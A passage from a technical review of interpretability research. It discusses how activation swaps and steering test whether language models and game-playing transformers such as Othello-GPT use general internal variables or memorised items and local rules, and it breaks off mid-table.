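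The same method was less reliable for some other two-step questions. It succeeded in 77.8% of cases when the prompt asked for the author of the book in which a character appears, 41.7% when it asked for the founder of the company behind a product, and 18.9% when it asked for the first name of a painting's artist. The model may have recalled more of the answers directly in the cases with lower rates, but the method may just as well have failed to find some features.

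Errors give some independent evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. Each model knew at least 19 of the 20 facts needed for each step, but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. The lack of a stored link from Hamlet to Copenhagen wouldn't explain why the model says "Denmark". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) notes that earlier work also found that models struggle with two-step questions unless they write out their reasoning.

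In some cases, supplying the intermediate value corrects the answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines prompts of the form "The person who wrote this book died in", with the title of a work in place of "this book". The model, Qwen2.5-7B, could name the authors when asked directly, but the author was almost never decodable at the point in the two-step prompt where the second step needs it. Replacing the activation there with the model's own activation for the author raised accuracy from 27% to 39% on 758 questions. If the model recalled the place of death directly from the work, this replacement would not help. Most answers were still wrong, so a missing intermediate value is only part of the difficulty.

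There is also evidence that models sometimes skip the intermediate step. In another test from the same paper, the model kept its original answer on 7.9% of questions when the subject was changed to one with a different intermediate value. Those answers must have come from something else in the question. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes knowledge-editing work in which researchers change a fact inside a model and then ask two-step questions that depend on it.

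 Failures on those questions often stem from neurons that link the first entity directly to the last, so the old answer survives the edit.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the activation for the intermediate entity with one for the same entity from a different fact, and repeats this test throughout training. The swap should leave the answer unchanged. The paper concludes that a model learns to answer new two-step questions as its representations of an entity in different contexts become more alike. A model that ignored the activation would also keep its answer, so the test is most useful alongside swaps that should change the answer.

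Longer chains fit the step-by-step picture less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied activations into another prompt and recorded which entities the model then named. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate entity at the subject only from layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The order in which entities become decodable is weak evidence about the order in which the model uses them, but this result counts against assuming that each step has its own layers.

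### What swaps show about memorised text

With ordinary factual questions, nobody knows exactly what the model memorised. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) avoided this problem in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by adding the text to the training data themselves. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training one copy of each on the original data and another on that data with new passages inserted repeatedly. Only the second copy saw these passages, and it learned to recite parts of them when given an opening stretch, called the trigger.

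For each recited token, they replaced the residual stream at one layer and one position in the trigger with its value from a random text. They then checked whether the model still produced the memorised token. If $q_l$ is the share of replacements at location $l$ after which it does, the dependency score of token $t$ is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l q_l$$

The paper prints a maximum here, but only the minimum gives the values it describes. If a replacement at the most damaging location leaves the token intact in 20% of cases, the score is 0.8. A score of 0 means no single replacement in the trigger affects the token.

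Many tokens in the recitation didn't depend on the trigger, and the share that depended on it shrank as the recitation went on. If the trigger simply retrieved a stored passage, every token should depend on it. Some tokens instead followed the structure of the sentence, with an object depending on the verb before it and a closing bracket on its opening bracket. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the trigger, especially its rarer words.

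A low score doesn't prove independence, because another part of the trigger, or the words already recited, may carry the same information.

Comparing the two versions supports the view that recitation relies partly on ordinary prediction. The version that had never seen the passages still predicted about 25% of the memorised tokens correctly. For the rest, Huang and colleagues transferred activations from the reciting version into the other. Transferring the last layer's activations produced the next memorised token in 85% of cases, but hardly any transfer produced the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the receiving version used its own attention or feedforward block. These results come from a model with 160 million parameters, so larger models may differ.

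Memorised text can therefore depend on abstract activations in the middle layers, and finding such a dependence is no evidence against recall.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

A model may have one answer in memory but give another because it appears in the prompt. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied this choice with false claims such as "The grass is definitely purple," and with a second version of each prompt that presented the claim as an unverified rumour. Models followed the confident claim much more often, so the researchers looked for an activation that represents the claim's authority.

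They took the average difference between high- and low-authority prompts, using only claims that agreed with the model's memory. This kept the conflict itself out of the measurement. They then swapped the component along this direction between matched prompts with false claims, at eight layers. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of answers that follow the prompt under high and low authority, their score is

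$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

where $L \leftarrow H$ means a low-authority prompt with the high-authority value. The score was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and close to zero for random directions. But it adds the effects of two swaps, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, a single swap moved the models only 34%, 28% and 15% of the way. Authority along this direction has a real influence on the choice, but most of the difference remains unexplained.

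Shih and colleagues next asked whether the signal carries over from questions about colours to questions about what objects are made of. They separated the direction of the swap from the values they inserted:

| Direction learned from | Values taken from | Gap closure on material questions |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Colours | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Colours | 68% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, so its lead over the first row means little, but its contrast with the middle row is clear. Inserting a value for high or low authority works in the new task when done along that task's own direction, but has little effect along the borrowed direction.

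A direction can also separate prompts well but have little effect when swapped. A direction learned from questions about US states separated high- from low-authority prompts about countries almost perfectly, and one learned from countries did the same for states, with scores of at least 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the largest effect of swapping along the borrowed direction was 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other, while authority normally changed the models' choices by 0.45 to 0.49. This may be partly because these swaps changed one layer at a time, while the colour experiment changed eight.

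In this study, "memory" covers anything the model learned in training. The authority signal affects whether the model gives a remembered answer, but not whether it reaches that answer directly or in steps.

### A single direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a broader claim. They had GPT-4o rate exam questions by how much reasoning they require, and added mathematics problems to the reasoning group and factual questions to the recall group. They then took the difference-of-means direction $r$ from recall to reasoning and added it to the activations with a strength $\alpha$:

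$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. Hong and colleagues chose the sign to suit the type of question and tuned the strength on separate examples. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the exam questions that require reasoning, from 49.0% to 53.1% on school mathematics problems, and from 33.4% to 35.6% on questions about facts. Across four models and six question sets, accuracy rose in all but two cases, where it stayed the same.

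The most relevant test used new versions of the school mathematics problems with different numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the new versions than on the originals, and a slight push even raised accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the original problems in training and partly recalled their answers.

But the two groups of questions differ in other ways, such as how many numbers and calculations they involve. In reply, Hong and colleagues point out that one direction separates the groups across subjects, languages and question formats, and that programming tasks, which need both abilities, fall near the boundary. This makes it less likely that the direction reflects a superficial cue, but it could still reflect something like the need for several written steps.

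Steering also raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on 184 questions where the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. This result is weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues had selected only questions that the model got wrong. Accuracy could only rise, and almost any disturbance might have corrected a few answers.

Even if the direction does separate reasoning from recall, it identifies at most a general mode of processing, not a task variable like Texas or the sum of two numbers. The same vector goes into every question, so it can't carry the value that a particular answer depends on. Adding it should make performance better or worse, not produce a specific new answer. A direct test would combine the two kinds of intervention by pushing the model towards recall and then replacing Texas with California. If the push makes the model rely on stored answers, the replacement should change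 the answer less often than it does without the push.

### The results each explanation predicts

A swap of Texas alone can't measure a direct route from Dallas to Austin. For that, a researcher also needs the opposite swap, which replaces Dallas with Oakland but holds the Texas activation at its original value. The predictions for the capital question are then:

| Intervention | Stored link only | Two steps only | Both routes |
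|---|---|---|---|
| Texas becomes California | Austin | Sacramento | The stronger route decides |
| Dallas becomes Oakland, Texas held fixed | Sacramento | Austin | The stronger route decides |
| Both change | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Texas comes from a question about Houston | Austin | Austin | Austin |

The last row checks for general damage, because any other answer would mean the swap had disturbed something besides the state. All five Haiku swaps are of the kind in the first row.

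Researchers can easily miss the mixed case if they record only the top answer. Suppose the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Austin" is −6 at first and +6 when both activations change. If changing Texas alone adds 8, the difference becomes +2 and the model answers "Sacramento". If changing Dallas alone adds the other 4, the difference becomes −2 and the model still answers "Austin". Both answers match the "two steps only" column, although a third of the effect came through the direct route.

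An average effect over many questions doesn't show whether a model combines both routes on each question or uses different routes for different questions. Suppose one model uses both routes on every question, with an effect of 8 through the intermediate step. Another relies entirely on that step for two thirds of the questions, with an effect of 12, and on stored links for the rest, with an effect of 0. Both models average 8, so researchers have to report the effect for each question separately to tell them apart.

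## Telling one general variable from many local rules

A model that computes an intermediate value may use different rules for different inputs. For example, it could find the subject's number with one rule in short sentences and another in sentences with an attractor. If both rules write their result along the same direction, swapping the value along that direction changes "are" to "is" in both kinds of sentence, and the result doesn't show that there are two rules. As with the stored table of sums, a swap shows how later layers use a value but not how the network computed it.

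The later layers may also consist of many local rules, each reading the variable in a limited set of cases. An average score can then hide the cases that no rule covers. If a swap always works on 95% of pairs and never on the other 5%, its IIA is 95%, the same as for a general mechanism that fails at random 5% of the time. The best-known attempt to tell these possibilities apart concerns a network that predicts moves in a board game.

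### Editing a board square in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. The network received each move only as the name of a square, such as C5 or D6, and was never given the board or the rules.

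The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that left out every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so recall of whole games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network, but linear probes were wrong on more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than its colour. Black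 is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so no single direction represents black. Linear probes trained on the new labels were wrong on only 0.4% of squares.

Part of a probe's score requires only knowing which squares have been played, because a square stays occupied after that. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a predictor that is given who played each square and when, but does not compute changes of colour. Against this baseline, the evidence for a learned board representation is strongest when the probes use the labels "mine" and "yours".

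To test whether the network uses the board, both teams changed the recorded state of one square and left the list of moves alone. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their probe reported the new state. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction $d$ for the new state to the residual stream at every layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_{\text{square, state}}$$

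If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves should be exactly those. The error is the number of illegal moves among the network's top $N$ plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The table gives the average error against the edited board, first for the unedited network and then after the edit.

| Edit | No edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner, by gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
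| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner, by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is especially strong evidence that the network isn't just recalling memorized moves for familiar positions, because it can't have seen those positions in training. Later layers evidently use the owner of each square. The edits don't show how earlier layers compute the owner, or how many separate rules then use it.

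### Rules for particular squares

Later work found many local rules both before and after the board representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues discovered in 2024. A neuron in layer 1 applies the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule covers a small part of the board and is only roughly right, since it checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom. Other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

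Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably has a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules whose combined output is usually right. The architecture makes this plausible. A person would update the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do the same for a full game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

Singh and colleagues looked for rules systematically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron in the feedforward blocks. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical neuron detects that a move to one particular square has become legal along one particular diagonal.

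To test these descriptions, they chose two patterns of discs for each square, either of which makes a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern. This should hurt the prediction when the move is legal through the first pattern, but not when it is legal through the second. The table gives the share of positions in which the move lost most of its probability, for the 48 squares outside the centre of the board.

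| Probability left after the intervention | Legal through the first pattern | Legal through the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Under 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Under 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

A single procedure that checked every line in the same way would not fail on one diagonal while still working on the others. But in about two thirds of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the rules found so far are only part of the mechanism. The results were also weaker for the 12 squares next to the starting discs, where the network seems to share more of its processing.

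These findings are compatible with the results of the edits. The trees take the state of the squares as input, and they worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board state that probes decoded from the network instead of the true one. Othello-GPT has a general set of variables, one for the owner of each square. Early local rules compute these variables and later local rules use them, so changing a square's owner changes the input to every later rule that depends on it, however many there are.

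Even so, the network may not rely only on the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the legal moves often became decodable at an earlier layer than the full board. When few empty squares remain, most of them are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in this phase, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network combines a shortcut with the board or corrects the shortcut later.

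### Different games that reach the same board

A general variable should also take the same value whenever the situation is the same. Two Othello games can reach an identical board by different moves, and after that the same moves are legal in both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test that needs no access to activations. If $q(s)$ is the true state after the sequence $s$, and $L(s)$ is the set of continuations the model accepts, then

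$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

The compression test checks whether a model treats the many histories that lead to one state as equivalent. The opposite test, distinction, checks whether the model accepts different continuations when the states differ.

Different states often allow the same next move, so checking only that move isn't enough. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore sample long continuations and count one as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

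They applied the tests to the network trained on random games and to a second version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones as it played out games.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction (share of true differences found) | Fully legal games, no moves replaced | Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random |
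|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Millière and Buckner cite this study, along with the work on heuristics, as evidence that Othello-GPT may lack a globally consistent account of the board. But the study found incoherence in the network trained on championship games, and Nanda and colleagues edited the one trained on random games, which nearly passes every test, so the two results don't conflict. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) draws the same distinction between the networks.

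The championship network's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because a pair of openings fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a move that the network gives less than 1% probability after the other opening. Expert players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games may give a legal but bad move a probability near that limit. The test with replaced moves avoids this problem by counting only illegal moves, and the championship network still failed it almost completely. The cause of that failure is less clear. The network learned from about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so the difference may come from the amount of data as well as the style of play.

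Even the better network is less reliable late in the game. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, a stricter measure than checking only its top choice. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Board probes also become less accurate in this phase, and legal moves often become decodable before the board does.

### Newer tests in chess and altered Othello

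Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched directly for failures in 24 chess models they had trained. They used an opponent that played only legal moves, chosen to make the model reply with an illegal one. The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the model's own predicted moves, 67% when it played random moves, and 97% when it searched for errors. All 24 models had such failures, so even models with low error rates on ordinary games had large gaps in coverage.

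Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose the moves that most confused a board probe. If the model relied on the decoded board, this should have caused many illegal moves. It caused them in 54% of games, fewer than random play did. They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read the last layer, after which the network does almost no more processing. As with grammatical number in BERT, information that no longer matters at the last layer may still have mattered earlier, and the Othello edits began in earlier layers.

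Recent work has strengthened the case for a general board in other ways. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each network on two games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

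Chawla and colleagues used the probe directions for one game to edit the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the other game's own directions. They also tested two games with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for these two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. Applying one rotation of this kind to the activations at almost any layer made the network predict the right moves under the other set of names.

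The network thus represents the board in the same format for both games. It can't use exactly the same procedure to work out the board, because the games change discs in different ways. A successful edit using a direction from the other game is therefore good evidence for a shared variable but no evidence for a shared rule. The edits also changed activations in all eight layers at once, so they don't show at which layer the two games begin to share a format.

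### Narrow neurons and a helix in arithmetic

Researchers disagree in a similar way about how general-purpose language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traces answers to a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain last digit. One neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classify it as responding to results from 4 to 6. It takes many of these neurons together to do a sum. For 27+15, neurons for results in the forties and neurons for results that end in 2 would both raise the score of 42.

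To test this, the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a given prompt. Accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They conclude that these patterns together explain most of the models' accuracy, and that the models neither use a general algorithm nor recall whole sums.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) starts from the way models encode the numbers themselves. It describes the activation for a number $a$ as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

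$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

$C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations, and each period $T$ contributes one circle. The circle with period 10 works like a clock face with ten hours, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Adding numbers then means adding angles. In 27+15, the last digits 7 and 5 correspond to 252° and 180°. These add up to 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the position of 2. The straight line and the circle with period 100 help determine the size of the answer.

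The researchers intervened by replacing an operand's activation with the value given by the fitted helix. This recovered much of the effect of restoring the complete activation, so the helix captures most of the information about the number that later layers use. The account of the addition itself is weaker, because the researchers found components that take in the helices for $a$ and $b$ and produce one for $a+b$, but did not establish exactly how the feedforward blocks combine the two.

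Both studies included the model GPT-J, so the disagreement can't simply reflect a difference between models. Much of it disappears once the claims are separated. The helix describes how the model encodes numbers, while the narrow patterns describe what single neurons do with them. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-2)}{10}\right)$$

One neuron responds most strongly to sums that end in 2 and not at all to sums that end in 5 through 9. On its own, it looks like a local rule about the last digit, but together with nine similar neurons for the other digits, it forms part of a general procedure for adding on the clock face. A neuron that responds to results in a certain range must also receive some information about the sum, and the helix is one way to provide it.

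Lindsey and colleagues' analysis of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also falls between the two accounts. For 36+59, one path estimates the size of the answer, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. The rule for 6 and 9 is narrow, but it applies to every pair of numbers with those endings. Neither path resembles the column method taught in school, which may partly explain why the search for a carry variable in *MIB* did so poorly.

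Swapping one part of the helix would help show how general the procedure is. If the model adds on the clock face, replacing only the period-10 part of 27 with that of 23 should make its answer to 27+15 end in 8, and the same kind of swap should work for every pair of operands. If the model instead depends on rules for particular numbers, the swap should work for some pairs and produce unrelated answers for others, so the researcher would need to report the results for each operand separately.

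### Following a chain of assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how one transformer moved from a shallow rule to a general mechanism during training. The researchers trained it on short programs in which each line sets a variable to either a number or the value of another variable. The network has to state the value of one variable at the end. The answer may be up to four assignments away, and each program contains other chains of assignments that don't affect it.

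To find the value of c in the program z=9, x=2, a=5, y=x, b=a, c=b, the network has to trace c to b, b to a, and a to 5. The numbers 9 and 2 are distractions.

Early in training, the network guessed among the numbers. It then learned a shallow rule that favours assignments near the start of the program, which would give 9 here. This rule is right whenever the relevant chain starts early, so accuracy rose well above chance even though the network wasn't following chains. Finally, it developed a mechanism that follows the chains and answers accurately.

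Wu and colleagues traced this mechanism by comparing programs that differed in the number at the start of the relevant chain, and moving activations from one run to the other. This showed where that number was at each layer. Millière and Buckner describe the result as a kind of addressable memory, in which specialised attention heads carry information between positions. The route this information takes depends on the program's structure but not on its particular letters or numbers.

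A different choice of source can show what a line's activation holds. Suppose the source program is z=6, x=8, a=3, y=a, b=x, c=b, in which c is 8. The researcher copies the activation at the line for b into the first program. The predictions are:

| What determines the answer | Answer for c after the swap |
|---|---|
| The activation holds the value of b | 8 |
| The activation holds the name of the variable that b refers to | 2 |
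| The network doesn't use the activation | 5 |
| The network follows the rule for early assignments | 9 |

A mechanism that follows the chain could give 2 at an early layer, where the line holds only a reference to x, and 8 at a later layer, after the value has arrived.

The same network relied on a shallow rule and later on a general mechanism, so its training checkpoints could also be used to check the tests. A test that gives the same result at both stages can't distinguish the two explanations. The evidence is limited to a small network trained only on this task. It shows that a transformer can learn a general mechanism for binding variables, but a model trained on ordinary text may still rely on something closer to the shallow rule.

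### Coverage, consistency and unexplained behaviour

A researcher can measure coverage by grouping inputs according to the local rules that might explain success on them, then reporting IIA for each group. In the assignment task, one group would be programs where the early-assignment rule gives the right answer, and the other would be programs where it doesn't. In Othello, the researcher would group inputs by square, direction and stage of the game. Failures spread evenly across the groups suggest noise or an imperfect choice of subspace, while failures that all fall in one group suggest a missing rule.

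Swaps between groups of inputs can test whether a network stores a variable in the same format across those groups, which swaps within a group can't. For example, if a network stores the subject's number in one place for short sentences and in another for long ones, swaps within each group may succeed while a swap from a short sentence into a long one fails. Successful swaps between groups, as in the altered Othello games, show that the groups share a format, but not whether the network computes the variable with one rule or several.

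To test for consistency, the source and the base should have the same value of the variable but reach it in different ways. For example, activations should be interchangeable between two games that lead to the same board, or between 2+7 and 4+5 at the point where the network holds only the sum. Because these swaps should leave the answer unchanged, the test again also needs swaps that should change it.

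The researcher also has to check more than the next token. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan. Its next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe could find the current intersection in 99% of cases. They also ran a compression test, which checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. The model passed every time when they compared just the next turn, but only half the time when they compared longer continuations.

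Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in large language models in 2024, using statements about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of statements allowed exactly the same arrangements, it treated them consistently in only 21% of cases. The test used only prompts, so the inconsistency could lie in how the model interpreted the statements or in how it used them afterwards. A swap between the two prompts could help locate it.

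Neither account explains all of the network's behaviour. Singh and colleagues ran two tests of how much the local rules explain. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the neurons that fitted a rule with the outputs of the decision trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons. The trees therefore preserve most of what those neurons contribute. But the rest of the network stayed in place, including more than half of the neurons in layer 5, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules are enough by themselves. Testing that would require disabling everything outside the proposed mechanism and checking which answers the network still gets right.

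A model's errors on a new task can also reveal local rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly trains a model on small new datasets that depend on the same underlying state, and examines how the model generalizes to other inputs. A model with a general variable should treat inputs with the same state alike. Models trained on planetary orbits predicted them well, but after further training on related physics problems, they did not apply Newton's laws and behaved as if they had learned separate rules for each task. Because this further training changes the model's weights, a failure may mean either that the model lacks the variable or that the new training didn't use it.

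## Testing the variable on new words, constructions and prompts

A swap may succeed only because the test sentences resemble those researchers used to find the variable. For example, a direction that separates "keys" from "key" might not work for a noun that wasn't in the model's training data. In a stricter test, researchers find the variable on one set of inputs, then fix the layer, position and direction so that new inputs can't influence the search. They then run the same intervention on new inputs where the model can't get the answer by recalling particular items.

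The new inputs should break whatever a rival explanation relies on. A new noun breaks stored links between particular nouns and verbs, but a rule tied to one sentence pattern would survive it, so ruling out such a rule takes a new pattern. Models also tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. The effect of the old intervention is therefore hard to interpret without the model's ordinary accuracy on the same inputs:

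| | The old intervention works | The old intervention has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly | The same variable probably serves the new inputs | The model probably uses another route or stores the variable differently |
| The model often answers wrongly | Later layers still read the variable, but earlier layers may give it the wrong value | The model may not use the variable here, or the search may have fitted the old inputs too closely |

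### Nouns whose number only a picture shows

In 1958, Jean Berko showed that children can form the plural "wugs" from "wug", a word new to them. A language model is harder to test this way because text nearly always reveals a noun's number through "-s", "these" or "are". In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) avoided this problem by using two Qwen3-VL models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, which accept pictures as well as text.

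Studdiford and Misra added two words to each model's vocabulary, a singular and a plural, written here as "wug" and "wugs". Each word was a single new vector, with no spelling for the model to use. Both vectors started at random values around the average of 28 singular nouns and their 28 plurals, so neither started out closer to the singular or the plural. They then trained only these two vectors and froze every other parameter, so the model could process the new words only with mechanisms it already had.

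In the picture version, the model saw an imaginary creature, either alone or with another of its kind. The captions were identical except for the noun, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". The text version had no pictures, and the sentences showed whether the noun was singular or plural, as in "The wugs shook their tails before running away". Each version had 15 examples per noun, and Studdiford and Misra repeated the training from 50 random starts. They decided when to stop training the picture version by testing how well it matched the nouns to new pictures, so agreement played no part in that choice. For the text version, they based the decision on sentences that test agreement.

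Both models use the same vector to read a word and to predict it, which may explain how a picture can teach a grammatical property. Given a picture of two creatures, a model presumably already assigns plural nouns a higher probability in the caption. Training makes "wugs" likely there too, which would move the word's vector towards those of other plurals, so the model would read "wugs" as a plural. A model with separate vectors for reading and predicting might learn less from the pictures.

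The vectors did move this way. Studdiford and Misra measured their movement along the direction from the average of 500 plural nouns to the average of the matching singulars. In the smaller model, pictures moved "wug" by 0.164 towards the singular and "wugs" by 0.118 towards the plural, while text moved them by only 0.088 and 0.051.

They then tested agreement on 2,800 pairs of sentences with up to three attractors between the subject and the verb. Both models chose the right verb more often than chance for every number of attractors, whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from text. But they were noticeably less accurate than on real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4% on nouns it had learned from pictures, where chance is 50%. With pictures of a different creature it averaged 67.4%, and with plain pink blobs it averaged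 69.5%.

### Old interventions on new nouns

Before adding the new words, Studdiford and Misra fitted four kinds of intervention on sentences with real nouns. All four act on the last word before the verb. DAS and attribution patching swap in values from the matching sentence with the other grammatical number. DAS swaps the value along a single direction, while attribution patching is used here to select which feedforward activations to swap. The difference-of-means and probe methods add or subtract a fixed amount along their directions.

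Studdiford and Misra tested these interventions on real nouns, attractors and verbs that they hadn't used for fitting. If a method required choosing a layer, they kept the layer that worked best on real nouns. They then replaced the subjects with "wug" and "wugs" and ran the interventions again. The average log odds-ratio was generally above zero for all four methods and both ways of learning, so the interventions still pushed the model towards the other verb form.

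The two swaps are better evidence than the two methods that add a fixed amount. Adding a constant can change the verb even if the model has no information about the new noun, because the constant itself supplies the number. A swap copies the value from a sentence about "wugs" into one about "wug", so it can favour "are" only if "wugs" has already produced a plural value at the place where researchers found that value for real nouns.

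Studdiford and Misra fitted a regression to the results from both models to compare the two ways of learning. Learning from pictures instead of text changed the log odds-ratio by −0.068, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.65). This doesn't prove that the two ways are equal, but the estimate is fairly precise. Its standard error of 0.149 gives a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.22, while each additional attractor lowered the log odds-ratio by 0.875. The true uncertainty may be larger, because many of the results share the same learned vectors.

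The regression also left out attribution patching. When Studdiford and Misra repeated the experiment with four more pairs of learned vectors, attribution patching worked less well for nouns learned from pictures than for nouns learned from text, but only in sentences with attractors. The study covers two fairly small models from the same family, one language, a few pictures and one way of teaching new words.

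Even so, the picture version rules out a stored link from the new noun to its verb, since the model never saw the noun with a verb that revealed its number. It doesn't rule out generalisation by similarity. If the vector for "wugs" ends up close to those for "dogs" and "cats", the model may treat "wugs" like those words. The successful swaps also show that the model uses the same direction to carry number to the verb for old and new nouns.

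### Memorisers that seem to learn categories first

How a model learns such a direction is a separate question. Some linguists think that children learn general categories early and how individual words are used later. Others think that children first store examples and gradually form categories from them. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied whether GPT-2 small first learns general categories or how individual words are used.

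Jian and Manning compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which often take a recipient after "to the", with verbs such as "go" and "walk", which take a place. They recorded GPT-2's next-word predictions at 450 points in training and measured how much the predictions differed between each pair of verbs. Predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within the same class did. With another pair of classes, both differences began at the same time. In a baseline that only counted the words near each verb, verbs within a class diverged first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

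Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested this reasoning on simulated learners that can only memorise. One of them keeps a separate count for every verb and estimates the probability of word $t$ after verb $v$ as

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}_v(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $n$ is the number of words it has seen after that verb and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The learner behaves as if it had already seen every word $k$ times, so a large $k$ makes it slow to react to any single observation. No information passes between verbs, and the learner has no representation of a class. The order in which it seems to learn nevertheless depends on $k$:

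| $k$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
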